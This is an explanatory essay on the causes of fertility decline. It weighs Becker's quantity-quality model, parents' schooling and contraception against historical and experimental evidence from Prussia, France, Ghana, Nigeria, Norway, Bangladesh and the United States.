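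A small initial change can therefore have a large effect on family size. Suppose schooling starts to raise earnings, and parents decide to spend a little more on each child. Each additional child now costs more, so couples who are still having children stop earlier. With fewer children, it costs less to improve schooling for all of them, so parents spend even more on each, which raises the cost of another child again. The process stops when parents would rather have another child than spend more on the ones they have.

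The model can also explain why richer families might have fewer children even if they like children just as much. If the family's budget doubles to 120, it could still have six children and spend 20 on each. But a child at that standard costs twice as much as before, so the parents may prefer five children at 24 each. Becker and Lewis assume that as people get richer, their demand for quality rises much faster than their demand for number. If the two rose together, births would be less likely to fall.

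A later version of the model doesn't need income to reduce births at all. Becker, Cinnirella and Woessmann (2010), in *The Trade-off between Fertility and Education*, measure the cost of children as a share of the parents' time:

number of children = share of time for children / (share to raise one child + share to school one child)

If parents spend 60 per cent of their time on children, and each child takes 10 per cent to raise and gets no schooling, they have six children. If schooling takes another 10 per cent per child, they have three. Wages do not appear in the formula because doubling them doubles both what parents can earn and what they give up by spending time on children. In this version, families become smaller only if the cost or appeal of schooling changes, or the time each child takes.

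Becker and Lewis also assume that parents spend the same on every child. Without that assumption, the family with six children could educate one child for 20 units and raise the others for 10 each, at a total cost of 70 instead of 120. East African herders did something similar when they left most of their animals to one son. More expensive schooling therefore reduces births much more where parents feel they must treat their children alike, or where the law requires it.

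Twins offer a test of the trade-off, because they often give parents one more child than they had planned. *Gary Becker on the Quantity and Quality of Children* (Doepke, 2014) reviews twin studies in Norway and Israel, which found that family size made little or no difference to children's education, and similar studies in India and China, which found that larger families did it some harm. Doepke suggests that where schools are free and children are not allowed to work, parents have little reason to take one child out of school when another arrives. The Chinese evidence is mixed, since Nancy Qian found that first-born children were more likely to be in school where the one-child policy was relaxed to allow a second child.

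A campaign against hookworm in the American South around 1910 provides better evidence than twin studies that parents have fewer children when schooling becomes more valuable. Twin studies test whether an extra child reduces schooling, which is a different question. Hookworm made children anaemic and tired, so they learned less. Hoyt Bleakley and Fabian Lange found that where the campaign removed the parasite, school attendance and literacy rose and births fell. Healthier mothers and fewer child deaths are unlikely to explain the fall in births, because few adults had hookworm and it rarely killed children.

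### Skills and the growth of industry

The model shows how more expensive or more rewarding schooling could make families smaller, but not why schooling changed when it did. Unified growth theory, which the economists Oded Galor and David Weil introduced in 1999, tries to explain both the change in schooling and the start of modern economic growth. In their account, a larger population produces more new ideas, so technology improves faster. At first, most of the extra income supports more people, and living standards barely rise. Eventually technology changes quickly enough that educated workers, who adapt better to new methods, earn noticeably more. Parents then have fewer children and educate them, which slows population growth and speeds up technological progress further.

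In *The Demographic Transition*, Galor (2011) concludes that rising demand for human capital (workers' skills and knowledge) was the main trigger for the fall in births. According to the economics blog Stochastic Trend (2010), Galor rejects three other explanations: higher incomes, fewer child deaths, and financial markets that let people save for old age instead of relying on children.

If schooling set off the decline, births should have fallen first where children went to school first. Becker and colleagues give early enrolment figures for children aged 5 to 14 in England and France and 6 to 14 in Prussia.

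| | Share of children in primary school | Start of the lasting fall in births |
|---|---|---|
| Prussia | 58% in 1816, 80% in 1849 | 1880s or 1890s |
| France | 51% in 1850, 86% in 1901 | second half of the 18th century |
| England | 11% in 1855, 25% in 1870 | 1870s to 1890s, depending on the method |

England fits the theory fairly well, since births fell soon after enrolment took off. In Prussia, most children were in school at least thirty years before births fell, while in France only half were in school several decades after births fell there. Enrolment is an imperfect measure of the demand for skills, because Prussian parents may have sent children to school for religious reasons or because officials told them to. Still, the figures make it unlikely that mass primary schooling started the decline in births everywhere.

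### Work, old age and the flow of wealth

Children can also become more expensive because they stop earning. Suppose a child costs 15 units to raise but earns 5, for a net cost of 10. A family with 60 units can afford six children if they work, but only four if they don't. Children's earnings can be a large share of a poor family's income. According to the Minneapolis Fed's *Why Johnny Can't Work*, the World Bank economist George Psacharopoulos found that working children in Venezuela contributed about 27 per cent of household income. England made school compulsory only in 1880, when births were already falling, so the law may have sped up the decline but cannot have started it.

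Pensions might have had a similar effect by giving old people an income that did not depend on their children. Becker and Barro, in *A Reformulation of the Economic Theory of Fertility*, predict that births fall as social security grows. But state pensions came too late to start the European decline. Germany passed its pension law in 1889, Britain in 1908 and France in 1910. Private savings seem unlikely to explain it either, because before 1780 the richest Englishmen, who least needed their children's support, left the most surviving children.

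Drawing on fieldwork in West Africa in the 1960s and 1970s, the Australian demographer John Caldwell developed a general theory of fertility decline based on the direction in which wealth flows between generations. He argued that in traditional societies wealth flowed from children to parents over a lifetime, through farm work, gifts, and care in old age, so large families made parents better off. In his view, schooling and the spread of Western ideas about family life reversed the flow, and parents then gained by having few children.

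Kaplan (1994), in *Evolutionary and wealth flows theories of fertility*, tested this among foragers and small-scale farmers in Paraguay and Peru by measuring how much food people of each age produced and ate. Children ate more than they produced until their late teens. Older adults still produced more than they ate and gave the surplus to their children and grandchildren. Wealth therefore flowed from parents to children, yet families were large.

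Kaplan's measurements show that Caldwell's claim isn't universally true. They are weaker evidence about farming societies with land, livestock and paid work, where children can be more useful. Mead Cain estimated that by age 15, boys in a 1970s Bangladeshi village had repaid everything they had consumed. Both findings are compatible with Becker's model, which doesn't require children ever to have been profitable. If the cost of a child rises from 10 units to 20, parents have a reason to have fewer children, whichever way wealth flowed before.

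### The value of women's time

When women can earn more, looking after a child costs them more in lost pay. Suppose a husband earns 60 units, his wife could earn 20, and each child takes a tenth of her working time. A child then costs 2 units, or 2.5 per cent of what the couple could earn. If she could earn 40 instead, the couple's possible earnings rise by 25 per cent, but the cost of each child doubles to 4 units, or 4 per cent of the new total.

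A model of Sweden by Zvi Eckstein and colleagues, summarised by Doepke, suggests that both rising wages and better child survival made families smaller. In the model, rising wages alone would have reduced births per woman by 0.85 between 1856 and 1946, and falling child deaths alone by 0.62. Together they reduced births by 1.81, more than the sum of their separate effects. When most babies die, much of the cost of having children goes on those who do not live, but as more survive, the cost becomes mainly the parents' time, which higher wages make more expensive. This interaction depends on how the model treats wages, and in Doepke's schooling model the combined effect was smaller than the sum.

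Higher pay for women cannot fully explain why richer families had fewer children. Jones, Schoonbroodt and Tertilt report in *Fertility Theories* that among Americans born between 1830 and 1960, 10 per cent more income was associated with about 3 per cent fewer children. The link was about as strong in the earliest generations, when few wives worked for wages, as in the latest.

In rich countries this link has since weakened. Doepke, Hannusch and colleagues (2022), in *The Economics of Fertility*, find that fertility there now depends more on how easily women can combine a career with a family, which depends on family policy, flexible jobs, social norms and how much fathers do. Marginal Revolution's *New developments in the economics of fertility* (2022), a summary of the same research, notes that in many high-income countries richer people no longer have fewer children, though Italy and Spain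 are exceptions. Countries where more women work now tend to have more births, probably in part because parents can pay for childcare. According to the summary, the quantity–quality model no longer fits these countries well.

### Prussian counties in 1849

Sascha Becker, Cinnirella and Woessmann carried out the most direct historical test of the quantity–quality trade-off, using censuses of 334 Prussian counties in 1849, a generation before Prussian births began their lasting fall. Local birth records did not yet exist, so the economists counted children aged up to five for every woman aged 15 to 45, which had the advantage of leaving out babies who had died. The average was 64 children per 100 women. The authorities enforced school attendance only loosely, and enrolment varied from 33 to 99 per cent.

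Counties where a larger share of children were in school had fewer young children per woman. Allowing for industry, town life, religion and other differences, counties with enrolment 10 percentage points higher had on average 1.8 fewer children per 100 women. Schooling might have reduced births, but parents with fewer children might also have found school easier to afford, and income could have affected both.

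To separate these possibilities, Becker and colleagues looked for influences on schooling that should have affected births only through schooling. One was the share of large estates, whose owners gained little from educated farm workers and did not want to pay for schools. Another was distance from Wittenberg, where Martin Luther had preached that every Christian should be able to read the Bible. Counties closer to Wittenberg had more schooling. The researchers compared counties using only the differences in enrolment that estates and distance could predict. In this comparison, enrolment 10 percentage points higher meant about 5 fewer children per 100 women, a reduction of 8 per cent.

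They tested the reverse effect, of births on schooling, using the ratio of men to women. Where men were scarce, fewer women married and had children, for reasons that probably had little to do with schooling. Ten more children per 100 women reduced enrolment by about 12 percentage points. So the trade-off worked in both directions, as Becker's model predicts, before Prussian births had started to fall.

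These estimates depend on the assumption that large estates and distance from Wittenberg affected births only through schooling. Large estates might have had more births for other reasons, perhaps because their labourers married young or could find work for their children. The two sources of variation gave similar answers, which is reassuring unless both are biased in the same direction.

The national trend also casts doubt on the size of the effect. Prussian enrolment rose by 22 points between 1816 and 1849, which should have reduced the number of children per 100 women by about 11 if the larger estimate is right. The number fell only from 67 to 64, and Becker and colleagues attribute that drop to food shortages in the late 1840s. Higher incomes may have offset the effect of schooling, or schooling may explain differences between counties better than it explains changes over time.

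Counties with more children in school in 1849 also saw steeper declines in births to married women between 1890 and 1905. Where enrolment had been 10 percentage points higher, births fell by a further 1.3 per cent. Even the full gap in enrolment between the least and most schooled counties would correspond to a further fall of less than 9 per cent. By 1890 the schoolchildren of 1849 were parents and grandparents, so their own education may have mattered as much as what they wanted for their children.

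### Rural France

French births began to fall when most people still lived by farming and few worked in factories. By the 1850s, when about half of French children were in primary school, the birth rate had already dropped by about a third. France did not make schooling compulsory until 1882. The demand for industrial skills, the end of child labour, pensions, women's careers and better infant survival all came too late to have started the fall.

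So if costlier children made French families smaller, something must have become more expensive in the eighteenth-century countryside, most likely land. A 12-hectare farm gives six heirs 2 hectares each, or three heirs 4 each. The revolutionary laws of 1793 and 1794 required parents to divide their property equally, so they could no longer keep a farm whole by leaving it to one child. For these families, land worked much as schooling does in Becker's model, since parents could give each child more by having fewer children.

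But if Blanc is right that the decline began in the 1760s, these laws came a generation too late to have started it. Many French regions had already divided land equally for centuries. So had parts of south-western Germany, where births did not fall until the late nineteenth century. Equal inheritance may have strengthened the decline, but it does not explain why France was first.

The French case also shows that the model can be too flexible. If "quality" can mean schooling in Prussia and land in France, researchers can find a cost to explain almost any decline after the fact. The model is testable only if they say in advance which cost rose, when and for whom. Unified growth theory does this, and rural France is strong evidence against it as a complete account of how births began to fall.

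### Poorer countries today

The usual arguments about the cost of children predict larger families among the poor, who give up less income to raise children and whose children can start earning early. This prediction held for most of the twentieth century, but recently births have fallen most in low- and middle-income countries and among poorer, less educated women. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick conclude that none of the commonly cited explanations accounts for this pattern.

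They consider three popular explanations for the decline. They think smartphones, which may reduce the time people spend together, have sped up the decline more than caused it. Higher housing prices have an ambiguous effect because they make owners richer and renters poorer. They accept the third explanation, changing preferences and social norms, "more by elimination than by conviction".

Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick conjecture that modernity itself is responsible. They argue that in a society of large organisations and formal credentials, a third child is expensive and childlessness is cheap. This is still partly a cost argument. If a decent job requires a long education everywhere, poor parents face much the same cost per child as richer ones but have less money to pay it. They add that women's position outside the home has changed faster than men's inside it. Goldin similarly argues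 that in rich countries, some women with careers have no children because they doubt that men will give up traditional roles.

Small changes in cost could have large effects because people can only have a whole number of children. Suppose that out of 100 women, 10 have no children, 20 have one, 50 have two and 20 have three. The average is 1.8. If the 20 women with three stop at two instead, and 15 of those who would have had two have none, the average drops to 1.3, though nobody has moved from a large family to a small one. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick say that it takes "very little" to cause such a fall, but 35 of the 100 women had to change their behaviour. A small change in cost could cause that only if many of them were already nearly undecided.

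They also see no economic force that would push births back up to replacement. They expect fertility to stay near 1 child per woman in East Asia, settle at around 1.2 in Latin America, and perhaps hold near 1.5 in northern Europe, where men and women share family life more equally. Within countries, they expect richer and better-educated people to have more children than poorer ones, the reverse of the old pattern.

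This is still a conjecture, and "modernity" is harder to measure than school fees or wages, but parts of the conjecture can be tested. If it is right, birth records in countries such as Colombia and Thailand should show third births becoming rarer and childlessness more common, with the largest changes where jobs depend most on credentials. If the main change is instead that most women are having one child rather than two, the conjecture would not explain most of the decline.

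## Did parents' schooling make families smaller?

Women who stay at school longer usually start having children later, but they do not always end up with fewer. Longer compulsory schooling reduced completed family size in England and West Germany, but researchers found no reduction in Norway or five other European countries. Studies in Ghana and Nigeria found that young women with more schooling had fewer births, but those women had not yet finished having children. Schooling is also a poor explanation for the first national fertility decline, because French couples began having fewer children when France was less educated than England, Prussia and Sweden.

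### From the classroom to the birth rate

The simplest effect of schooling is to delay births. Girls who are still at school seldom marry or have babies, so two more years of school can put off a first birth. Economists call this the "incarceration effect". By itself it changes when women have children more than how many they have. Suppose one woman has children at 20, 23 and 26, and another has them at 24, 27 and 30. At 25 the second woman has one child fewer, but by 30 both have three.

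Schooling can also raise a woman's pay, which makes each child cost more in lost earnings but makes children easier to afford. In *Is Education Always Reducing Fertility?*, Fort, Schneeweis and Winter-Ebmer (2016) add that schooling may improve a woman's chances of marrying, and of marrying a man who earns more, both of which could lead to more births.

Educated women may know more about contraception or use it more effectively. Ajefu (2019), in *Measuring the causal effect of women's schooling on contraceptive use in Nigeria*, found that schooling made women more likely to use it. Fewer of educated mothers' children may also die, so these mothers can have fewer births and still raise as many children.

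A wife with more schooling may have more say at home, which reduces births if she wants fewer children than her husband. School can also introduce girls to new ideas about family life, as Caldwell argued, and those ideas may then spread to neighbours who never attended. Changes in ideas are the hardest of these effects to measure, because surveys record years of schooling much better than how it changed pupils' ideas.

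### Why the correlation proves little

Fort and colleagues cite the demographer Vegard Skirbekk's review of 528 samples that compared people with more and less education. The more educated group had fewer children in more than 88 per cent of the samples.

Part of that pattern arises because having children can cut schooling short. A girl who becomes pregnant at 16 may leave school, and she will probably have more children than her classmates. Her short education then looks like the cause of her large family. Richer parents may also keep their daughters at school and encourage them to marry late. Districts with good schools often have better clinics and jobs. Women who most want a family may choose to leave school early.

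These biases do not all exaggerate the effect of schooling. In a simple comparison of Nigerian women, Osili and Long (2008), in *Does female schooling reduce fertility?*, found that each extra year of school was associated with 0.11 fewer births before age 25. When they tried to isolate the effect of schooling, their estimate more than doubled. Isolating the effect requires, as in the Prussian study, something that affects births only through schooling, such as a lottery or a new law.

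### A scholarship lottery in Ghana

In 2008 the economists Esther Duflo, Pascaline Dupas and Michael Kremer began a trial with 2,064 rural teenagers who had places at secondary school but had not enrolled, usually because they could not pay. A lottery gave 682 of them four-year scholarships. Of the women who won, 67 per cent finished secondary school, compared with 40 per cent of those who did not win. Because the winners were chosen at random, family background and ambition should have been about the same in both groups.

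*The Impact of Free Secondary Education* reports that women with scholarships had 0.217 fewer children by age 25 than women without them. In the latest follow-up, *Intergenerational Impacts of Secondary Education* (Duflo, Dupas and colleagues, 2025), women without scholarships had an average of 1.33 children in 2019, and women with scholarships had 0.15 fewer. In 2022, the average for women without scholarships was 1.77, and the gap was 0.135.

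Duflo and colleagues conclude that the winners had mostly caught up, because the 2022 gap is not statistically significant. But the gap hardly changed after 2019, and the margin of error in 2022 runs from 0.33 fewer children to 0.06 more, which is consistent with either a complete catch-up or a lasting difference. The women were then about 30, and Ghana's total fertility rate is about 3.4, so many of their births were probably still to come. The trial therefore gives clearer evidence of delayed births than of fewer births overall.

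The gap in first pregnancies opened only around 2013, when most of the winners had left school, so time in class does not fully explain the delay. Nearly all of the early reduction was in unwanted pregnancies. By 2016, 38 per cent of the winners had ever lived with a partner, compared with 50 per cent of the others. This was the only difference in family life that remained statistically significant after Duflo and colleagues adjusted for the number of outcomes they tested. Women's earnings did not clearly rise until 2020, so later partnership explains the early delay better than lost pay does, unless the women were already planning for better jobs.

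The scholarships also appear to have saved children's lives. Among children of women without scholarships, 3.5 per cent died before their first birthday, and the rate among the winners' children was about half that, though this estimate rests on only 50 deaths. Multiplying births by survival to age five gives about 1.68 surviving children per woman without a scholarship and 1.59 per winner. This gap of 0.09 is a third smaller than the gap in births.

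By 2022, men who had won scholarships had about as many children as men who had not, although men may not know about or report all of their children.

### Free primary schools in Nigeria

Nigeria's government made primary school free nationwide in 1976 and paid for new classrooms. The number of pupils rose from 4.4 million in 1974 to 13.8 million in 1981, when federal funding ended. The western region had introduced free primary schooling in 1955, so the programme made the most difference elsewhere.

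Osili and Long used a 1999 survey to compare women born between 1970 and 1975, who were young enough to benefit, with women born between 1956 and 1961, who were too old. They tested whether births had fallen more between the two generations in states that received more classroom money per person. They estimate that each extra year of schooling led to 0.26 fewer births before age 25, compared with an average of 2.35. Other versions of the calculation gave reductions of up to 0.48 births.

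These women were also too young to have finished having children. Using a later survey, Osili and Long estimated that each year of schooling meant 0.36 fewer births before age 30. The gap did not start to close between 25 and 30, as it should have if women had only postponed their births, so some of those births may never have happened.

A simpler comparison in the same study raises doubts about the size of the effect. Compared with women in the west, women in the other states gained about 1.5 years of schooling and had 1.1 fewer births before age 25. That is 0.7 fewer births per year of schooling, nearly three times the main estimate. Schooling is unlikely to have such a large effect, so something else may also have changed more in one region than in the other. Osili and Long found no sign that the regions were already diverging among older women, and a sudden spread of contraceptives is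 an unlikely explanation because few Nigerians used modern contraception.

Even a reduction of 0.36 births per woman for each year of schooling is modest compared with a whole fertility decline. At that rate, a fall from six births to two would require about 11 more years of schooling for every woman, unless educated women also influenced their neighbours to have fewer children.

### Longer compulsory schooling in rich countries

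Norway provides the best test of whether women who delay births go on to have them later. Between 1960 and 1972 its municipalities raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine, at different dates. *Education and Fertility* (Monstad, Propper and Salvanes, 2008) studied 290,604 women born between 1947 and 1958 and counted their children in 2002, when the youngest was 44. It compared women who grew up under the old and new rules, allowing for lasting differences between municipalities and between years of birth.

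Monstad and colleagues found that each extra year of schooling cut the chance of a teenage first birth by 8 percentage points, a large effect given that about 17 per cent of all the women had one. But it reduced the number of children per woman by only 0.009, with a margin of error from 0.18 fewer children to 0.16 more. A large effect on family size is unlikely, but a moderate one is possible. They also found no clear effect on childlessness.

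Fort and colleagues found that the effect of schooling differed between countries. England raised its school-leaving age from 14 to 15 in 1947, and each extra year of schooling there led to about 0.3 fewer children per woman. Reforms in Austria, Denmark, France, Italy and the Netherlands seem to have had the opposite effect, adding 0.2 to 0.3 children per woman for each extra year. Women with more schooling still had fewer children on average in those five countries. Fort and colleagues suggest that women who wanted large families had tended to leave school early, which made schooling look as if it reduced births.

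The table shows the change in children per woman for each extra year of schooling. The Ghanaian figure is the 2022 gap divided by the 1.46 years of education that the scholarships added for women.

| Change in schooling | Effect of one extra year | Age at which researchers counted children |
|---|---|---|
| Ghana, scholarships from 2008 | 0.09 fewer, possibly none | about 30 |
| Nigeria, free primary school from 1976 | 0.26 fewer, then 0.36 fewer | 25, then 30 |
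| Norway, reform of 1960–72 | no detectable change | 44 or older |
| England, reform of 1947 | about 0.3 fewer | 45 or older |
| Five continental countries, reforms of 1936–75 | 0.2 to 0.3 more | 45 or older |

The English estimate depends on a single reform, so anything else that affected women born just after the cut-off could distort it. Britain raised the school-leaving age again in 1972, and two research teams studied that reform. Fort and colleagues report that one team found no significant effect on family size, and the other found 0.27 more children for each extra year of schooling.

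Longer schooling also seems to have reduced births in West Germany, by about 0.15 children per year of schooling according to an estimate that Fort and colleagues cite. *The Effect of Education on Fertility* (2023) attributes this to mothers' large loss of pay and the shortage of public childcare. This is plausible, but Norway was short of childcare too, with 13 places for every 100 children under seven in 1977, when many of the women in the Norwegian study were having children. However, Norway had generous benefits for single mothers, and from 1978 mothers could take 18 weeks of leave on full pay.

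An average can also hide opposite changes in different families. *The effect of education on overall fertility* found that longer compulsory schooling in Canada made women more likely to have at least one child but less likely to have several.

All these reforms affected girls who would otherwise have left school as soon as they could, so they provide little evidence about the effect of a university degree. Fort and colleagues cite a study of Minnesota twins, who averaged more than 13 years of education, in which the better-educated twin tended to have fewer children. Comparing twins removes most differences in upbringing, but one twin may still have studied longer because she was less interested in having a family.

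### Literacy and the first declines

If parents' schooling started the fertility decline, births should have fallen first where adults were best educated. Few people in the eighteenth century left a record of their schooling, so historians count how many brides and grooms signed their names in the marriage register. The French figures below come from a nineteenth-century survey by Louis Maggiolo, a retired school official, and the English ones from the historian Roger Schofield's sample of parishes.

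| | Education before or near the start of the decline | Start of the lasting fall in births |
|---|---|---|
| France | 47% of grooms and 27% of brides signed, 1786–90 | second half of the 18th century |
| England | about 60% of grooms and 35–40% of brides signed, after 1754 | 1870s to 1890s |
| Prussia | 58% of children in primary school, 1816 | 1880s or 1890s |
| Sweden | most adults could read, though fewer could write, by about 1800 | 1880s or 1890s |

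Blanc (2023), in *The Cultural Origins of the Demographic Transition in France*, gives an even wider gap, with French literacy in 1750 at half the level of England and Wales. Macmillan's textbook page *Popular Literature* instead puts France ahead in 1800, with two in three French men literate and just over half of English men. Maggiolo found that people in northern France were much more likely to sign their names than people in the south, so the textbook's French figure probably fits the north better than the whole country. But even by the textbook's figures, almost nine in ten Scottish men were literate by 1800, and Scottish births did not begin their lasting fall until late in the nineteenth century.

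Literacy was rising in France, and the change may have mattered more than the level, but most of the fall in births must have had another cause or have come from women who could not sign their names. The share of brides who signed rose from about 14 per cent in the 1680s to 27 per cent a century later. If each additional literate woman had three fewer children than she would have had otherwise, the average would drop by 0.4. In *France's baby bust* (Works in Progress, 2023), Blanc estimates that births per woman fell from more than 4.5 to 3.5 in less than forty years.

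Regional differences within France support the same conclusion. Births fell early in Provence, even though it was in the less literate south. Blanc finds that the weakness of the Catholic Church predicts an early decline much better than any other local condition in the comparison.

Schooling fits some later declines better. About half of English brides could sign their names in 1840, three-quarters in 1870 and nearly all by 1900, so births started to fall as literate women were becoming the great majority. White Americans were also highly literate when their births began to fall. But most New Englanders could read in the eighteenth century, when they still had very large families, and two or three generations of educated parents in Prussia and Sweden also had very large families.

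## Did contraception cause the fall?

Modern contraceptives did not start the fertility decline. French births had been falling for at least sixty years when rubber condoms went on sale in the 1850s, and during the first declines couples relied mostly on withdrawal, abstinence and abortion. Better methods later sped up the fall in some places, including the United States in the 1960s and rural Bangladesh after 1977. In Burkina Faso, where married women wanted six children on average, three years of free contraception made no detectable difference to births.

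### Old methods and new ones

In the popular account, births fell because new birth control allowed people to have sex without having children. To explain the first declines, the new methods would have had to arrive before them. Charles Goodyear patented vulcanised rubber in the United States in 1844, and manufacturers were selling rubber condoms by the end of the 1850s. The German doctor Wilhelm Mensinga introduced the diaphragm around 1880. American regulators approved the first contraceptive pill in 1960.

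Rubber contraceptives and the pill came much too late to explain the fall in France. The timing fits England better, since births there began to fall between the 1870s and the 1890s. The Bradlaugh–Besant trial of 1877, over a pamphlet on birth control, also gave the subject wide publicity. But rubber goods were still expensive for most working families. The pill came after births had fallen in Europe, North America and Japan. Japan's steep post-war decline came mainly through abortion and condoms, and the country did not approve the pill as a contraceptive until 1999.

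The older methods existed long before small families became common. Potts and Campbell (2009), in *History of Contraception*, write that Europeans knew of withdrawal and abortion throughout the Middle Ages. They also quote the French aristocrat Madame de Sévigné, whose daughter had three children by the age of 22. In 1671 she advised her daughter to have someone else sleep in her room to keep her husband from temptation. Some couples could have used these methods for centuries, so the methods alone cannot explain why births began to fall when they did.

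Potts and Campbell, who favour wide access to contraception, argue that nineteenth-century prudishness held back its use. In the United States, the Comstock Act of 1873 banned sending contraceptives through the mail, and most states passed similar laws, but fertility still fell. Bailey and Hershbein report that married American women born around 1850 had about 5 births, those born in 1875 had 3.3, and those born in the early twentieth century had 2.3. The laws may have slowed the decline, since Joanna Lahey found higher fertility where such laws restricted birth control.

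### How couples managed

In 1778 the French writer Jean-Baptiste Moheau complained that people were cheating nature even in the villages, by which he probably meant withdrawal. British women who had married before 1910 and limited their families had also mostly relied on withdrawal, according to a 1940s survey for the Royal Commission on Population.

The most detailed American evidence comes from Clelia Mosher, who in the early 1890s began asking married women about sex, contraception and their children. David and Sanderson (1986), in *Rudimentary Contraceptive Methods and the American Transition to Marital Fertility Control, 1855-1915*, conclude from the answers that couples combined unreliable methods with infrequent sex. Mosher's group was small, but the women had about as many children as other urban wives of professional men. David and Sanderson also confirmed by simulation that the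 methods the women reported, combined with how often they said they had sex, could produce families as small as theirs.

An approximate formula from Bailey and Hershbein helps to explain how poor methods could work so well:

births ≈ fertile months of marriage / (average months to conceive + infertile months per birth)

In this made-up example, a woman has 16 fertile years of marriage, and each pregnancy and the nursing that follows make her infertile for 20 months.

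| | Average months to conceive | Births |
|---|---|---|
| No birth control | 8 | 6.9 |
| A method that prevents 80% of conceptions | 40 | 3.2 |
| The same method, with half as much sex | 80 | 1.9 |

A contraceptive method that fails one time in five more than halves family size, and having sex half as often brings it below two children. If Mosher's women were typical, the popular account is partly backwards, because these couples had fewer children partly by having less sex.

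David and Sanderson estimate that the share of white, American-born couples who successfully prevented births rose from 35 per cent of those who married in the early 1860s to 76 per cent of those who married between 1910 and 1914. They also looked at couples in the Northeast who limited their births and married in the late 1880s, when the bride was in her twenties. Those who had any children had 3.09 on average. At the death rates of the time, about 2.3 of those children would live to their early twenties, so these couples were barely replacing themselves more than seventy years before the pill.

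### Wanting fewer children

A couple may have six children because they want six, or because they want three and cannot prevent the rest. Better contraception by itself can reduce births only in the second case. Comparing contraceptive users with non-users cannot show which case is more common, because people who want small families have the most reason to use contraception.

The economists Robert Michael and Robert Willis modelled this choice in 1976. As Bailey (2009), in *Momma's Got the Pill*, explains, the cost of a method in their model is

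cost = cost of starting + cost per birth avoided × births avoided

Birth control takes effort and discomfort as well as money. Suppose that, counting all three together, withdrawal takes nothing to start and 4 units per birth avoided, while the pill takes 10 units to start and 1 per birth avoided. A couple who want to avoid two births will choose withdrawal, at 8 units instead of 12. A couple who want to avoid six will choose the pill, at 16 units instead of 24. The pill therefore helps most where couples already want far fewer children than they would have without birth control. It can even lead to more births, because a couple who would like a third child can worry less about having a fourth.

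The best-known case for the importance of how many children women want is the economist Lant Pritchett's *Desired Fertility and the Impact of Population Policies* (1994). Using surveys of women in developing countries, Pritchett measured desired fertility by recalculating each country's total fertility rate without the births that exceeded the number of children each woman said she wanted. Differences in desired fertility accounted for about 90 per cent of the differences in actual fertility between countries. In Cameroon in 1978, for example, actual fertility was 6.4 births per woman and desired fertility was 6.1. In Sri Lanka in 1987, the figures were 2.6 and 2.2.

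Women may be reluctant to say they did not want a child they already have, which would make desired fertility look closer to actual fertility than it is. Pritchett checked for this by looking instead at whether women with two, four or six children said they wanted another, and the result hardly changed.

Another objection is that women without reliable contraception may not consider a small family possible, so they never say they want one. Pritchett replied that contraception is too cheap to have much influence on the decision to have a child. He estimated that even for a household with an income of $1,500 a year, a child cost more than $5,000 to raise, about a hundred times the cost of preventing a birth. He compared contraception to motor oil, since few people would buy an extra car if oil were free. His argument is convincing about money, but as he acknowledged, contraception also has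 other drawbacks, such as side effects, long journeys to a clinic and a husband's disapproval. Some women may find these much harder to bear than the price.

Pritchett also compared two surveys, taken several years apart, from each of 17 countries. On average, actual fertility fell by 1.08 births per woman and desired fertility by 1.32. He argued that if better access to contraception had driven the decline, the gap between the two should have narrowed, but it widened in 11 of the countries.

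Knowles, Akin and Guilkey (1994), in *The Impact of Population Policies*, agreed that social and economic change was a very important cause of falling births, but disputed that family planning programmes had only small effects. One weakness in Pritchett's argument is that the gap between actual and desired fertility can stay the same even when people become much better at preventing births. Suppose women without birth control have seven children, one every three years from age 20 to 38. Those who want six will have one too many. If their daughters want only two, they must prevent four of the remaining five births to have just one too many. The gap is one birth in both generations, so the fall in desired fertility accounts for the whole decline in births. But the daughters could not have had smaller families without some way to prevent those four births, though it need not have been a modern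 method or a government programme.

The economists Isabel Günther and Kenneth Harttgen later repeated Pritchett's analysis. Their results mostly supported his, according to *Forming a family is not like playing blackjack*, an article from C-Fam, a socially conservative advocacy group. But they also found that women in sub-Saharan Africa were less able than women elsewhere to have the number of children they wanted.

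### Matlab

Experiments that change access to contraception provide better evidence than surveys. The most famous began in October 1977 in Matlab, a rural part of Bangladesh. In half of the area, educated local women visited every married woman of childbearing age once a fortnight. They offered pills, condoms, injections and intrauterine devices, and advised them on side effects. The other half, the comparison area, had only the usual government services. Within 18 months, the share of women using contraception in the programme area had risen from 7 to 33 per cent. By 1980, the total fertility rate was 5.1 in the programme area and 6.7 in the comparison area.

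That gap of 1.6 births was much larger than the eventual difference in family size. *Thirty-five years later* (Barham, Champion and colleagues, 2021) followed 1,820 women until 2012 and counted all the children they had borne. The last column adjusts for differences between the two areas before the programme.

| Women born | Births per woman, comparison area | Births per woman, programme area | Adjusted difference |
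|---|---|---|---|
| 1938–49 | 7.20 | 6.66 | 0.52 fewer |
| 1950–61 | 5.72 | 4.95 | 0.67 fewer |
| 1962–73 | 4.30 | 3.51 | 0.50 fewer |

The lifetime gap was smaller partly because many women were using contraception to postpone births. Between 1977 and 1984, contraceptive use in the programme area rose from 7 to 26 per cent among women who wanted more children, but only from 46 to 49 per cent among those who wanted no more. The gap was also smaller because some of the older women had most of their children before the programme began, and because the comparison area had similar services by 1989. But the programme did more than change the timing of births, since women in the two older groups had their last child at least a year earlier there than in the comparison area.

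Joshi and Schultz (2013), in *Family Planning and Women's and Children's Health*, estimated a larger reduction in fertility from village data, about 17 per cent. Barham and colleagues found differences equal to between 7 and 12 per cent of births in the comparison area. Neither estimate comes from a randomised trial, because the organisers divided Matlab into neighbouring blocks instead of choosing villages by lottery. Fertility in the two areas was similar beforehand, but something else that affects fertility may have changed more in one than in the other.

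Even in the comparison area, the youngest women had 2.9 fewer births than the oldest, more than four times the largest effect of the programme. Government services and the wider programme after 1989 may have contributed to that fall, but most of it probably had other causes, including a desire for smaller families. The programme also reduced child deaths, so the two areas probably differed less in surviving children than in births.

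Free supplies were not enough to lower fertility in an earlier project in Matlab. In 1975 workers began delivering free pills and condoms to homes in some villages, but in the second year fertility was 1.8 per cent higher in those villages than in the rest. Pritchett argued that the 1977 programme succeeded because it made contraception "cheaper than free" by also reducing the inconvenience, the side effects and the fear of disapproval.

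### The pill in the United States

When the pill arrived, 24 American states still had Comstock-era laws against selling contraceptives. Bailey used these laws to measure the pill's effect. In 1965, married women in states with sales bans were 25 to 30 per cent less likely to have used the pill than similar women in other states in the same region. That year, in *Griswold v. Connecticut*, the Supreme Court struck down the state's ban on using contraceptives, and other states began to relax their laws. By 1970 the difference in pill use had almost disappeared.

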